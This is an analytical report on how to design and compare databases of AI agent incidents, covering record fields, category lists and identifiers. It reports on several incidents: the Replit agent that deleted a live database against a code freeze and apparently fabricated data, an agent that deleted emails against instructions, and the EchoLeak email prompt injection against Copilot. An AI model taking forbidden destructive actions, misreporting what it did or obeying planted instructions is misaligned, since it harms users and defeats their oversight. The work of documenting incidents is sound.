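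The Replit case suggests a third value, for the authority the user gave the agent. Replit's platform allowed the agent to change live data without asking, but Analytics India Magazine reported that the user, Lemkin, had a directive file prohibiting further changes without explicit permission. A record of only the platform's limits and the agent's behaviour would show nothing wrong, because the agent violated the user's instructions while staying within what the platform allowed. The third value also determines whether an event fits the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which depends on limits the operator imposed.

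It is also worth recording the tools available to the agent separately from the tools it used. A list of the tools used helps investigators reconstruct the event, particularly if it includes the arguments the agent passed and the responses it received. A tool can cause harm because it malfunctioned, or because the agent chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong arguments or used it at the wrong point. A list of the tools available shows whether the agent had more access than its task required, which Ezell and colleagues count as a contextual factor. An agent that deletes a database while fixing the colour of a button has probably been given too much access, but readers can see this only if the record also describes the task.

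AIR uses causal role to separate an agent's own actions from attacks on the agent and from human actions on its output. This role affects which remedy would help. Suppose an agent recommends deleting a customer's account. A permission check on the agent would help if the agent then deleted the account itself, but not if an employee read the recommendation and deleted the account.

In practice, these roles can overlap and be hard to determine. AI Investigations observes that prompt injection makes an AI system both a target and an instrument. AIR permits only one role per record, so it codes EchoLeak by the action Copilot took and records the attacker's email in the pathway field. AI Investigations also points out that an investigator seldom knows at the start whether the agent acted, was used or was attacked. Coders should therefore be able to revise the role as evidence arrives. It is also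 worth flagging doubtful cases, as Kumar and colleagues do. They flagged 113 of their 487 records, almost a quarter, including 65 of the 380 in which they decided that the agent had acted.

### The Replit record, field by field

A record of the Replit deletion can combine AIR's fields with the most useful additions from the other two lists. Two of the record's values rely on messages from the agent. Tom's Hardware quoted one stating that the agent had run database commands without permission.

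| Field | Value | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Product and vendor | Replit's coding agent | Replit's chief executive, in Fortune |
| Model and version | Unknown | None |
| Surface | Coding agent | All accounts |
| Autonomy allowed by the platform | Could change live data without approval | SaaStr |
| Authority given by the user | No changes without permission | SaaStr, Analytics India Magazine |
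| Autonomy exercised | Semi-autonomous | Coded by Kumar and colleagues |
| Tools available | Live database; rest unknown | SaaStr |
| Tools used | Database commands; exact commands unknown | Agent's output, in Tom's Hardware |
| Account the agent acted under | Unknown | None |
| Memory contents and messages between agents | Unknown | None |
| Causal role | Agent acted | Replit's chief executive, in Fortune |
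| Attack pathway | No attacker | No account mentions one |
| Safeguard: code freeze | Typed instruction; agent broke it | SaaStr |
| Safeguard: separate databases | None at the time | SaaStr |
| Safeguard: rollback | Present; worked | The Register |
| Outcome | Realized harm; data recovered | Fortune, SaaStr |
| Reason for the command | Unknown; output mentions panic | Agent's output, in Fortune |
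| Change afterwards | Separate live and development databases | Fortune, Replit |

Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, but most of the other values in the table come from Lemkin, including those from news outlets that used his posts and screenshots. The table is therefore less well supported than it looks. Four fields (the model, the account, the memory and messages, and the reason for the command) are unknown or supported only by the agent's own explanation. These fields cover much of what an engineer would need to reproduce the failure.

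"No attacker" is a fairly safe inference from the fact that Replit didn't mention one. Replit had every reason to mention an attacker if it had found one, but its chief executive attributed the deletion to the agent. But AI Investigations found no published investigation of the event, so the record should mark the value as inferred.

Each safeguard needs its own row. With a single safeguard field, a coder would have to choose between "failed" for the freeze, "none" for the missing separation and "worked" for the rollback, and any of these would be misleading. The rollback also belongs in a different category because it could limit the damage but not prevent the deletion.

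Sources disagree about the recovery. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed. The Register later quoted a post by Lemkin saying the rollback had worked, while Fortune wrote that he had recovered the data manually. The last two accounts are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback himself. A coder can safely record that the data was recovered and add a note that the method is uncertain.

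The order of events is also in doubt. According to the OECD entry, the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and fake reports before he discovered that the database was gone. If so, the fabrication could have concealed earlier bugs, or there could have been more than one episode of it. Readers would see this disagreement in a dated list of steps with a source for each, but not in a record with separate boxes for "deleted data" and "fabricated data".

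The field for what changed afterwards also needs care. Replit says its current system automatically creates a separate live database when a user publishes an app, provided the development database contains data. Users with an older type of database have to turn the option on themselves, so "fixed" would be too strong for a record about the product as a whole.

Unlike this record, the OECD entry on the PocketOS deletion names both the model and the coding tool around it. It also gives the length of the outage, 30 hours. A coder could enter all three facts without access to private logs, so they are good candidates for required fields.

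### Unknown, none, not applicable and not yet coded

An empty field can mean at least four things. *Unknown* means a coder checked the sources and did not find the answer. *None* means a source establishes that something was absent, as SaaStr does for the separate databases. *Not applicable* means the question does not arise, for instance when a field asks about messages between agents and the system had only one. *Not yet coded* means nobody has checked.

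Confusing "unknown" with "none" can change a finding. If someone read the 390 AIR records without a stated safeguard outcome as "none", at least 80% of the events would appear to have involved no safeguard. Kumar and colleagues instruct coders to treat silence as unknown, and they exclude safeguard outcomes from their statistical analysis. Leaving out the 390 records would also bias the result, because the other 97 come from sources that discussed a safeguard, and journalists are more likely to discuss one when it has failed.

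AIR also has a good example of how to record "not applicable". Its coders link records to a published list of ten security risks for agents. The list does not cover 36 of the events, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI, so the coders mark these as out of scope. If they left the field blank, a later user might think they had forgotten to fill it in.

The tool access field is more puzzling because its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. For many events, the sources probably contain nothing useful about it. But SaaStr described the Replit agent's direct access to the live database, so a coder could have entered at least that. Perhaps the field requires a complete list of tools and permissions, which SaaStr did not give. If so, it requires too much detail for public sources, and a partial answer would be better than none. If nobody has tried to fill in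 the field, its value should be "not yet coded" instead of "unknown".

These gaps also affect how a database should be described to visitors. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public site for AIR, describes the registry as recording what an agent could touch and whether a safeguard existed and held. The schema has fields for both, but a visitor could easily assume that most records have known values in them, so it would help to show the share of known values beside each field.

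The status "not yet coded" becomes important when a database adds a field. Suppose the editors decide in 2027 to record whether an agent had long-term memory. Every older record will lack the value, and labelling them all "unknown" would imply that someone had checked the sources. The database should store each value's status separately from the value, with the date of the last check. Editors could then find the old records that still need coding, and researchers could leave them out of comparisons in the meantime.

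### How much to require

A long form can capture evidence before it disappears. Text that an attacker slipped into an agent's context may exist only while the agent is running, and companies delete logs on a schedule. A fact that seemed unimportant at the time may be impossible to recover a year later. Short records can also omit differences that matter for prevention. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle with similar injuries. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a coarse scheme could classify them as the same kind of failure.

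Each extra question about the agent discourages some volunteers from reporting and leads others to guess. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the administrative burden could cause further failures, and they consider it an open question which elements should be mandatory and which optional. A long form also gives false reassurance if most of its answers are "unknown".

Enkrypt AI's submission form requires only a link to a primary source, one sentence on what the agent did and an address for replies. The registry's staff do the coding. This should encourage submissions, but it leaves more work for the curators. One person assigned or settled the initial labels for all 487 records, so each extra field meant another 487 decisions. The short form also misses things that only the reporter knows. Lemkin, for example, could have said exactly what permission he had given the agent, whether or not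 any article mentioned it.

A short set of mandatory fields seems the better choice for a public database, provided that coders must fill in every field but may answer "unknown". The fields could be the product and vendor, the model version, the surface, the autonomy exercised, the causal role, the attack pathway, each safeguard and how it performed, and the outcome. The Replit sources contain enough information to fill in all of these except the model version. That field should still be mandatory, because engineers need it and a company can supply it in a few words.

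A record should also include the access that made the harm possible, which for Replit was direct access to the live database. Public sources can show this, but a full inventory of the agent's tools is unrealistic for most events. The user's instructions could also be a core field, since people who complain about an agent usually say what they told it to do.

The other fields can be optional and appear only when relevant. If the agent had long-term memory, the form could include a field for what the agent read from it and wrote to it. If several agents took part, the form could include a field for the delegation chain. The coder should also write a few sentences on the sequence of events, because two crashes with identical labels may differ only in that sequence. Before making an optional field mandatory, the editors could try it on fifty existing records and see how often they can fill it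 in from the sources.

A database can reasonably ask more of companies than of volunteers, since companies hold the logs and can export much of the information automatically. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an August 2026 proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Under the proposal, participating companies would disclose certain agent mishaps and, as a separate task, preserve detailed records of what went wrong. With those details preserved, a company's first report to a database could be as short as a volunteer's, adding only the exact model version and whether someone has stopped the logs from being deleted.

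## Should attack and failure categories be free text or a fixed list?

An agent database probably works best if it stores a short description of what set off each event, in the coder's own words, next to a category from a fixed list. Editors can then change the list without losing the description. The weaknesses of each format determine how long the list should be and how much of the description to publish.

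### Strengths and weaknesses

Suppose three coders record EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot. One writes "indirect prompt injection", another "instructions hidden in an email" and the third "zero-click exploit". All three are right, but a search for "prompt injection" finds only the first. Any count from that search would depend on the coders' wording as much as on the attacks.

Free text can also expose secrets. People who describe a failure in their own words may name a customer, paste in part of a private email or explain how their company's systems connect. Somebody has to read every entry before publication to catch such details.

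Free text keeps details that nobody thought to ask about. In the Replit case, the most useful fact was that development work and the live service shared one database, and a fixed list of attack pathways probably would not have had an entry for that. Free text also lets editors recode old records. In the OpenClaw case, the operator said the emails were deleted because earlier conversation had been shortened. If the coder wrote that down and editors add a category for this cause in 2027, they can find the case with a search. If the coder chose "other", the editors will have to reread the sources for every "other" record, and some of those web pages may have disappeared.

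With a fixed list, people can't enter the same category under different names, and software can check the entries. Verizon maintains VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which organisations use to describe security breaches. One of its scripts checks each record against the schema and some additional rules. Another enters "unknown" where a value is missing and adds values that follow from others. For example, if a record describes hacking through a web application, the script lists a web application among the affected assets.

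The main cost of a list is that some events fit it badly. Kumar and colleagues sort the attack pathways in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) into eight families:

- indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads
- direct prompt injection, where the attacker gives the agent the instructions
- malicious component
- conventional vulnerability
- misuse
- physical environment
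- autonomous action with no adversary
- other

The Replit and OpenClaw deletions both belong under autonomous action with no adversary. However, separating the development and production databases would have prevented the Replit loss but not the OpenClaw inbox deletion.

Fixed lists also go out of date quickly. AIR's list of surfaces includes servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, so a list from 2022 would have had no entry for these servers. Coders who find no suitable entry choose "other". In AIR, 113 of the 487 records (23%) have "other" as their pathway family.

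### The arithmetic of detail

Every field added to a scheme multiplies the number of possible combinations. AIR has 12 surfaces, 8 pathway families and 4 levels of autonomy, which makes 384 combinations. Its 487 records average about 1.3 per combination. This is a simplification because a record may have several surfaces and so belong to more than one combination.

The average makes the situation look better than it is. If each record fell into one of the 384 combinations at random, about 108 combinations would be empty and 137 would contain a single record. Real events cluster, so even more would be empty. For example, only 25 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted involve an approval-gated copilot. Such copilots have 96 possible combinations of surface and pathway, so if each record had one surface, at least 71 of those combinations would be empty.

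A combination of categories with only one record is nearly useless for statistics. AIR has one record of an attack observed in use against an approval-gated copilot, and it involved realized harm. The rate of harm is 100%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 21% to 100%. For semi-autonomous agents, 24 of the 35 such records involved realized harm, giving an interval of roughly 52% to 81%. Even these ranges assume something close to a random sample, which AIR isn't. Kumar and colleagues made no precise adjusted comparison of autonomy levels because the approval-gated groups were so small. Their table crossed four disclosure routes with four autonomy levels, and even with only 16 cells, two held a single record.

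Adding the disclosure route to the original three fields would produce 1,536 combinations, more than three for every record. Merging the values into four surfaces, four pathways and two levels of autonomy would instead leave 32 combinations, with about 15 records each. But coding agents might then share a category with browser agents, and an engineer who protects coding agents would lose a distinction they need.

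A database can avoid this choice by storing detailed values that belong to broader groups. VERIS's *Threat Actions* suggests organising its long list of hacking methods under headings such as authentication attacks. Users can't select a heading, so they must choose a specific method. Researchers can still count incidents by heading when the specific methods are too rare to analyse separately.

### Categories as a protection for reporters

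Rare combinations also make it easier to identify who reported an event. For example, a company might report in confidence that someone attacked the memory store of its approval-gated agent, and the database might publish the record without the company's name. Suppliers may still know that the company runs such an agent and had trouble with it in May. If only one record matches, they can learn from the other fields which safeguard failed.

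This is partly why Pustozerova and colleagues prefer coarse categories to narrative, though the categories must still be fine enough to distinguish incidents that matter. They also consider differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was counted. A total of 60 is still informative after noise of two or three in either direction, but a total of one is not.

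The risk remains even if a database publishes only totals. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack in which someone submits crafted reports and combines them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if a database publishes a category only once it has five reports, a competitor could submit four invented ones and, if the category appears, learn that a real report exists. The researchers also warn that an attacker might target a company that must report incidents because the report would disclose confidential information. Longer reports would give such an attacker more to gain and leave more room for someone to hide protected information in the text.

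The argument is strong for confidential reports from companies. It is weaker for AIR and the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose records link to public articles that usually name the company, so removing the narrative would protect very little. Removing names can still protect private individuals. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to replace the name of an elderly fraud victim with a class such as "elderly scam victims" if the name doesn't help readers understand the incident.

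The main objection to using categories alone is that people usually notice a new cause in narratives first. If every reporter picks from a list, an unlisted cause can appear only as growth in "other", which doesn't show what the cause is. Pustozerova and colleagues cite VERIS as an example of the coarse categories they want, but VERIS records also have a free-text summary and notes. Their concern seems to call for separating what a database stores from what it publishes. Editors could read the narrative of a confidential report and release only its categories. Another approach is to remove identifying details from reports, as European aviation rules require.

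### How existing databases combine the two

AIR keeps the coder's detailed wording for the attack pathway and derives the family from it by fixed rules, so the same wording always produces the same family. If the editors wanted to split "malicious component" into plugins and software packages, they could change the rules, apply them to all 487 records at once, and check the results against the original wording. AIR treats safeguards the same way, deriving eleven kinds from free-text descriptions and allowing several per record.

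The 113 records in "other" show the limits of this method. Some may involve pathways that really are new, while others may use wording that the rules do not recognise. The eight families do not include "unknown", so events whose sources never explained the trigger may be there too. An editor should separate these groups, because a new pathway calls for a new category and unfamiliar wording only calls for a better rule. (These are not the same as the 113 records with a doubtful causal role.)

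AIID addresses a different problem, which is how to name companies, products and groups of people. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pair a specific tag with a reusable class. "Waymo LLC" goes with "Automated driving system developers", and "ChatGPT" goes with "Large language models" and "Chatbots". The specific tag records who or what was involved, while the class lets a researcher find similar incidents at other companies. Editors may add a class only if it describes the company's or product's role in the incident. A law firm that also develops software would not get a developer class for filing a brief with invented citations.

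Specific tags tend to accumulate synonyms, so AIID keeps one preferred name for each entity and treats abbreviations, former names and translations as aliases. A tool suggests likely duplicates by comparing names, but an editor has to confirm each merge, which the ordinary interface cannot undo. Failure categories would need the same review. "Data loss" and "data leak" look alike to a program that compares spelling, and merging them would combine deleted databases with stolen ones. The program could also miss the connection between "zero-click exploit" and "instructions hidden in an email", which are spelled very differently but can both describe EchoLeak.

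VERIS relies more heavily on fixed lists. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology*, it describes an incident along four main axes, each with its own list, and a record may have several values on one axis. The axes are the actor, the action, the asset and the attribute, which is the security property that suffered. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives the example of an employee who lost an unencrypted laptop:

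| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | Internal, end user |
| Action | Error: loss, through carelessness |
| Asset | Laptop |
| Attribute: availability | Loss |
| Attribute: confidentiality | 16 personal records, potentially disclosed |
| Summary (free text) | "Unencrypted laptop lost or misplaced by a hapless employee." |

The summary is much easier to read than the codes, but it omits the number of personal records, which the codes include. It also calls the employee "hapless", which suggests another reason to edit free text before publication.

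Fixed lists need not be burdensome. The simplest record in the VERIS starter guide marks all four axes as "unknown", and its only substantive facts are the year and that the incident was confirmed. An organisation can start with records like this and add detail as it learns which fields it needs.

A fourth approach lets coders create the list as they work. Pittaras and McGregor (2023) labelled 41 AIID incidents this way in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Coders created a tag when they needed one, linked it to passages in the reports and marked it as "known" or "potential". In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police mistakenly arrested him. The coders recorded the system's goal as translation and inferred the likely technical causes, such as limited training data, from similar incidents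 and expert knowledge.

Open tagging suits a new field because coders draw the categories from real cases. It is slow at first because coders also have to create the tags, which raised the time per incident from about three to five minutes to 20 to 30. At those rates, coding 487 records would take roughly 160 to 240 hours with new tags and 24 to 41 hours with existing ones. A sensible plan would be to tag the first fifty or so agent incidents openly and then switch to a fixed list.

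AIID allows several classification schemes for the same set of incident records. Its *List of taxonomies* includes this scheme, a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the MIT taxonomies. Each contributor is responsible for its own taxonomy.

### One list or several

A list can fail even if every label on it is clear. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (2012) sorted incident reports into thirteen categories adapted from an international classification, including infection and clinical procedure. The example for infection was a patient who developed one because someone had left a gauze in the wound. The infection was the harm, but the cause was a mistake during a procedure. A hospital that looked only under clinical procedure would miss this incident.

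The same problem would arise with agents if a database used a single list of six labels: prompt injection, excessive access, unauthorized action, malicious code, data loss and data leak. The table shows four real events coded first with that list and then with separate axes for the trigger, the mechanism and the harm. The last event comes from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026.

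| Event | Labels that fit on the single list | Trigger | Mechanism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Excessive access; unauthorized action; data loss | No attacker | Destructive command on a live database | Data lost, then recovered |
| OpenClaw inbox | Unauthorized action; data loss | No attacker | Deletion against the user's instruction | Emails deleted |
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection; data leak | Instructions in an email | Automatic retrieval, then disclosure | None documented; leak demonstrated |
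| Attempt on an open-source project | Unauthorized action; malicious code | No outside attacker | Submission of malicious code | None found; maintainer refused it |

If coders may choose only one label per event, they can correctly code these four events in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. The number of data losses could be zero, one or two, and "unauthorized action" could appear three times or not at all. With separate axes, the coder still judges each value but does not have to decide whether the cause of the Replit deletion matters more than the harm.

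Another option is to keep the single list and allow several labels per record. AIR does this with ten agent risks published by OWASP, an organisation that produces security guidance. The list includes both triggers, such as hijacking an agent's goal, and ways a fault spreads, such as cascading failures. Coders and rules assigned 964 labels to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records received more than one. Kumar and colleagues use the labels to find cases and check what tests cover, but do not treat the totals as measures of prevalence or risk.

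If coders can apply several labels to an incident, they don't have to choose just one. But a missing label is as ambiguous as an empty field, because the coder may have stopped after finding one good label. With a separate field for harm, the coder has to give an answer.

AIR's own lists mix different kinds of category. Its surfaces include both products, such as coding agents, and components, such as memory stores. A coding agent with a poisoned memory belongs under both, so it helps that AIR allows several surfaces per record. The pathway families also combine kinds of attack with "misuse", which describes a person's purpose. These flaws are tolerable because AIR records autonomy, causal role and harm in separate fields.

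Separate axes also have a weakness, because they do not show how their values are connected. The overview of VERIS warns that a record with an external actor, malware, a server and a loss of confidentiality shows only that all four were present somewhere in the incident, not that the actor installed malware that exposed the server's data. In the Replit case, separate codes for the actions (the deletion and the false statement about rollback) and the consequences (lost data and a possible delay in recovery) would not show which action led to which consequence. A short dated narrative would show this. Verizon has considered adding the sequence of events to a later version of VERIS, which suggests that people with long experience of coded fields also see this as a problem.

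### Evidence from hospitals

Patient-safety researchers have worked with both formats for decades. The national system for England and Wales described in *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* combined structured fields for the location and the reporter's view of how severe the harm was with free text for the event, its possible causes and the steps planned to prevent a repeat.

The most useful evidence for including narrative text comes from cases where it contradicts the code. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (2026) examined reports about injectable medication that staff had coded as "no harm" and reclassified some of them as harmful, which would have been impossible using the coded field alone. The reclassified reports tended to have longer narratives, with more about the effect on patients and their families. Those that kept the "no harm" code were often brief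 accounts of a failed process, such as a discrepancy in a drug count.

The reports in which the researchers found harm may be longer because staff write more when something serious has happened, or because the researchers could find harm only where staff had written enough to reveal it. If the second explanation is right, some of the incidents with short reports may also have harmed patients. Either way, a severity code chosen by the reporter is a poor substitute for a description of what happened to the patient.

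*An Approach to Assessing Patient Safety in Hospitals in Low-Income Countries* (2015) similarly found that coding alone lost important nuances in hospital observations, partly because the same staff member might follow good practice at one moment and poor practice at another. Codes also gave serious and minor problems the same weight. The researchers therefore wrote a narrative for each clinical area. The data came from observers, not from people reporting their own incidents, so they support the point about lost detail better than any claim about reporting forms.

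Free-text reports also have gaps. A 2026 paper on an AI tool for writing investigation reports, *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports*, cites earlier findings that incident reports often omit causes, effects on patients and follow-up actions. A box labelled "describe what happened" may not prompt a nurse to mention any of these. Separate boxes for what happened, why, and what changed would probably get better answers and still let people use their own words.

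None of these studies randomly assigned reporters to a format, and hospital staff differ from the outside coders who fill in most records about AI agents. The studies support keeping a narrative alongside the codes but do not show how long it should be.

### Coding the text afterwards

Software now makes it easier to collect free text first and categorise it later. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to analyse 400 incident reports from a maternity service in a UK hospital. One tool generated an initial set of themes, so nobody had to guess the list in advance. Three researchers reviewed the themes independently, the team merged, removed or renamed some, and two researchers checked a fifth of the coded data. The result was ten broad topics with subthemes that the team could count. The most common subtheme was discrepancies in documentation, with 115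 reports.

The tools could not recover what staff had left out. Interviews with 14 clinicians suggested that near misses and staff conduct were underreported and that complicated forms discouraged reporting. A database of AI incidents would have the same problem with records based on news articles. Although a language model can find every article that mentions a shared database, it will miss the Replit case if the only article it reads about that case omits the fact.

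Older methods needed a fixed list of categories and many examples before they could classify reports. Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, trained three statistical models on 3,861 medication reports that people had labelled by type of error. Rare categories are a particular problem for this approach. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (2024) describes 861 hospital reports in 25 classes. The researchers trained their models only on the seven most common classes, which contained 627 reports. The other 18 classes had 234 reports between them, an average of 13 each.

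Tests of language models may have the same bias towards common events. *Does one size fit all?* (2024) developed a way to evaluate language models on such reports, using data from seven of 26 categories. Rare agent incidents are often the ones engineers most want to find. A current language model can work from a written definition without thousands of labelled examples, so it can still assign rare categories, though not necessarily accurately.

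The time saved depends on the size of the database. At three to five minutes a record, a person could recode all of AIR for one new field in about a working week. At the same speed, the 47,243 reports in *Does one size fit all?* would take about 2,400 to 3,900 hours, more than a year's work for one person. AIR could therefore use a language model mainly to suggest labels and have a person decide each one. A database that receives thousands of reports a month would have to rely more on the model.

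Reports of agent incidents pose a security risk that hospital reports rarely do, because they may contain the text of an attack. If a coder pastes the EchoLeak email into a record and a language model later reads it, the model may follow the planted instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse reports, either to leak information or to insert it. A model that assigns categories should therefore have no access to confidential records other than the one it is categorising, and no tools for sending anything out. AIR reduces the risk by keeping only short excerpts and adding no new attack text.

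A database should also store who or what assigned each label. AIR does this for its OWASP codes. In 175 records, rules assigned all the codes, while 271 records retain at least one code from a curator. If a language model assigns labels, the database should store the model's version and the instructions it received. Otherwise, if a new model applies "malicious component" more often than the old one did, readers could mistake the change for a rise in attacks.

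### Keeping the list usable

Every category needs a short definition and an example close to its boundary. Pittaras and McGregor limited names to about three words and definitions to about 30. AIID's vocabulary includes notes on when a term does not apply, so editors know that "deepfake technology" is not a synonym for all synthetic media. In AIR, the OWASP category for tool misuse applies only when an agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges. The Replit deletion would be a good boundary example because the platform allowed the command but the user had prohibited it, so the definition should state whose permission counts.

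Coders should be able to choose several labels on an axis and mark one as the main one. Failures often have more than one cause, and Pittaras and McGregor's coders assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Coders should also be able to mark a label as "potential", as those coders did for just over half of their labels. Anyone who publishes totals will then need to say whether the totals count records or labels, since there will be more labels than records.

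The list should have a version number, and each record should include the version the coder used. Verizon keeps the permitted values for VERIS in a separate file from the schema because the values change more often, and it supplies scripts that convert records from older versions. A script can merge two labels by giving every record with either one the new label, but it can't split "prompt injection" into direct and indirect forms unless the record contains something else that distinguishes them, such as the coder's original description. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging tags can change the counts in AIID even though no new incident has occurred, so researchers should record the date of their copy.

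Choosing "other" should require a few words of explanation. IANA's *Incident Object Description Exchange Format v2 (IODEF)* documents a format for exchanging security incidents that has both a plain "other" and a special value directing software to the sender's own term in a separate field. Experts review additions to the format's official lists. An agent database could use the same arrangement, with editors reading the explanations every three months. This might also expose evasion, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know a reporting scheme may design attacks that do not show up in it.

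Editors also need a rule for when a recurring explanation becomes a category. They could reasonably start by requiring five records with the same explanation from at least three independent sources, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Without the requirement for independent sources, one researcher who publishes often could fill a category alone. A single site was the first source for 75 of AIR's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Editors could also review the whole axis when "other" exceeds 10% of new records, a threshold that AIR's pathway families are already well past.

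When editors add a category, they should search the old "other" records for cases that belong in it. Otherwise, incidents of that kind will appear to begin on the day the editors created the category. Atherton and McGregor advise against correcting old labels piecemeal, and prefer planned projects with a defined scope and a record of the changes. For a new category, the scope could be every record whose main label is "other", which in AIR would mean rereading 113 short descriptions.

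## How can records from different databases be compared?

Suppose a researcher wants to study every known case of a coding agent destroying data. She combines records from the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's monitor and the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) in one spreadsheet. She then has to answer three separate questions: which rows describe the same event, whether the databases have fields for the same facts, and whether a value such as "fully autonomous" means the same thing in each database.

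### Same event, same field, same meaning

The Replit deletion is Incident 1152 in AIID and AIR-2025-0061 in AIR. Neither number can be derived from the other, so a program that matches records by number would count the deletion twice. Such overlaps are probably common, because Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases when they built AIR.

Even after the researcher matches the events, a database may have no field for the fact she wants. AIR has a field for autonomy. The OECD's monitor had none when *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) summarised its contents. AIID covers autonomy only through an optional taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all AIID records have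 the core fields but most lack the optional classifications. If the researcher dropped every row without an autonomy level, she would be left mainly with records from AIR.

Fields that have the same name but different meanings are harder to spot. AIR and the OECD's reporting framework both have four levels of autonomy, but the levels can't simply be matched in order. The OECD's run from "no-action autonomy", for systems that only support a human, to "high-action autonomy". In EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot, AIR gives Copilot its lowest level, assistant, because Copilot had no continuing task of its own. But Copilot hardly belongs at the OECD's lowest level, because it fetched the email without anyone's approval. The two scales also measure different things, since AIR codes the independence an agent showed in the event and the OECD asks for the system's maximum.

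On CSET's current scale, a system is fully autonomous if it operates without simultaneous human oversight, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Nobody oversaw Copilot's retrieval as it happened, so an annotator could reasonably give EchoLeak the highest level on this scale and the lowest on AIR's.

Severity ratings also differ between databases. The older CSET taxonomy, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, rates harm that occurred or nearly occurred, so a robot that narrowly misses killing someone counts as "severe". The OECD's severity scale runs from hazard through incident to disaster, and the same near miss might count only as a serious hazard.

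A database can reduce these mismatches by storing both the level and the facts used to assign it. For autonomy, the coder could record whether a person approved the action, whether anyone was watching and able to stop it, and whether the agent had a continuing task. A researcher could then estimate the level on any of the three scales.

### Identifiers and aliases

The simplest way to show that two records describe the same event is for each to list the other's identifier. This works only if identifiers are permanent. After a merge, AIID redirects old numbers and AIR turns them into *aliases*, alternative names for the surviving record. Repeated merges can still create chains. If record A merges into B, and B later merges into C, A should point directly to C rather than through B. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to check for such chains when merging entries for companies and products.

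Redirects work for merges because each old number has only one destination. If editors split a record in two, an old citation could refer to either half. A sensible rule is to keep the original number with the original event, give the other half a new number, and add a note to both records.

An identifier should also not encode how the editors classified the event. Computer security has long kept identifiers separate from classifications. Each number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) identifies one vulnerability in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names types of weakness, such as SQL injection. If analysts decide they assigned a vulnerability the wrong type, they change its CWE label but keep its CVE number, so advisories and patch notes that cite the number remain correct.

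Kumar and colleagues followed this precedent by using only a year and a serial number in each AIR number. If they had called EchoLeak "INJECTION-39" and later moved it to another category, they would have had to either keep a misleading name or change it and break existing references.

AI has no widely accepted equivalent of CVE and CWE, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. One candidate, the AI Vulnerability Database, restarts its numbering each year, with V001 to V013 for 2022 and V001 to V027 for 2023. A citation of "V001" could therefore refer to either of two vulnerabilities unless it includes the year.

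One event can have several references that name different things. EchoLeak has at least three, including a CVE number listed in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode.

| Reference | What it names |
|---|---|
| AIR-2025-0039 | The demonstration, as one record in AIR |
| CVE-2025-32711 | The vulnerability in Copilot |
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | A type of risk on a list by OWASP, the security organisation |

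A list of related identifiers should state how each one relates to the record, for example "same event", "vulnerability involved" or "part of this campaign". If a later crime used the same vulnerability as the demonstration, it would have its own AIR record, but both records would cite the same CVE number. A program that treated a shared CVE number as proof of a duplicate would wrongly merge the two records.

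Some AIR records also link to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These links are optional, and Kumar and colleagues do not treat a missing link as evidence that no technique applied. Because ATLAS describes attackers' behaviour, it is probably of little use for the Replit deletion or the 91 other failures in AIR that involved no attacker. Anyone who used ATLAS to combine databases would lose most of these events.

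### Translating AIR into the OWASP list

When two schemes use different categories, someone has to write a crosswalk, a documented set of rules for translating one into the other. AIR's crosswalk to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a good example because Kumar and colleagues state the minimum evidence for each code:

| Code | Name | What a source must support |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent's aims, decisions or actions |
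| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation, authorisation or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or tampered plugin, package, model, dataset or update |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code ran where it should not have been able to, or escaped a sandbox |
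| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored or retrievable material affected later reasoning or tool use |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forged, intercepted, replayed or altered a message in transit between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spread to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relied on deceptive or incorrect output and took the consequential action |
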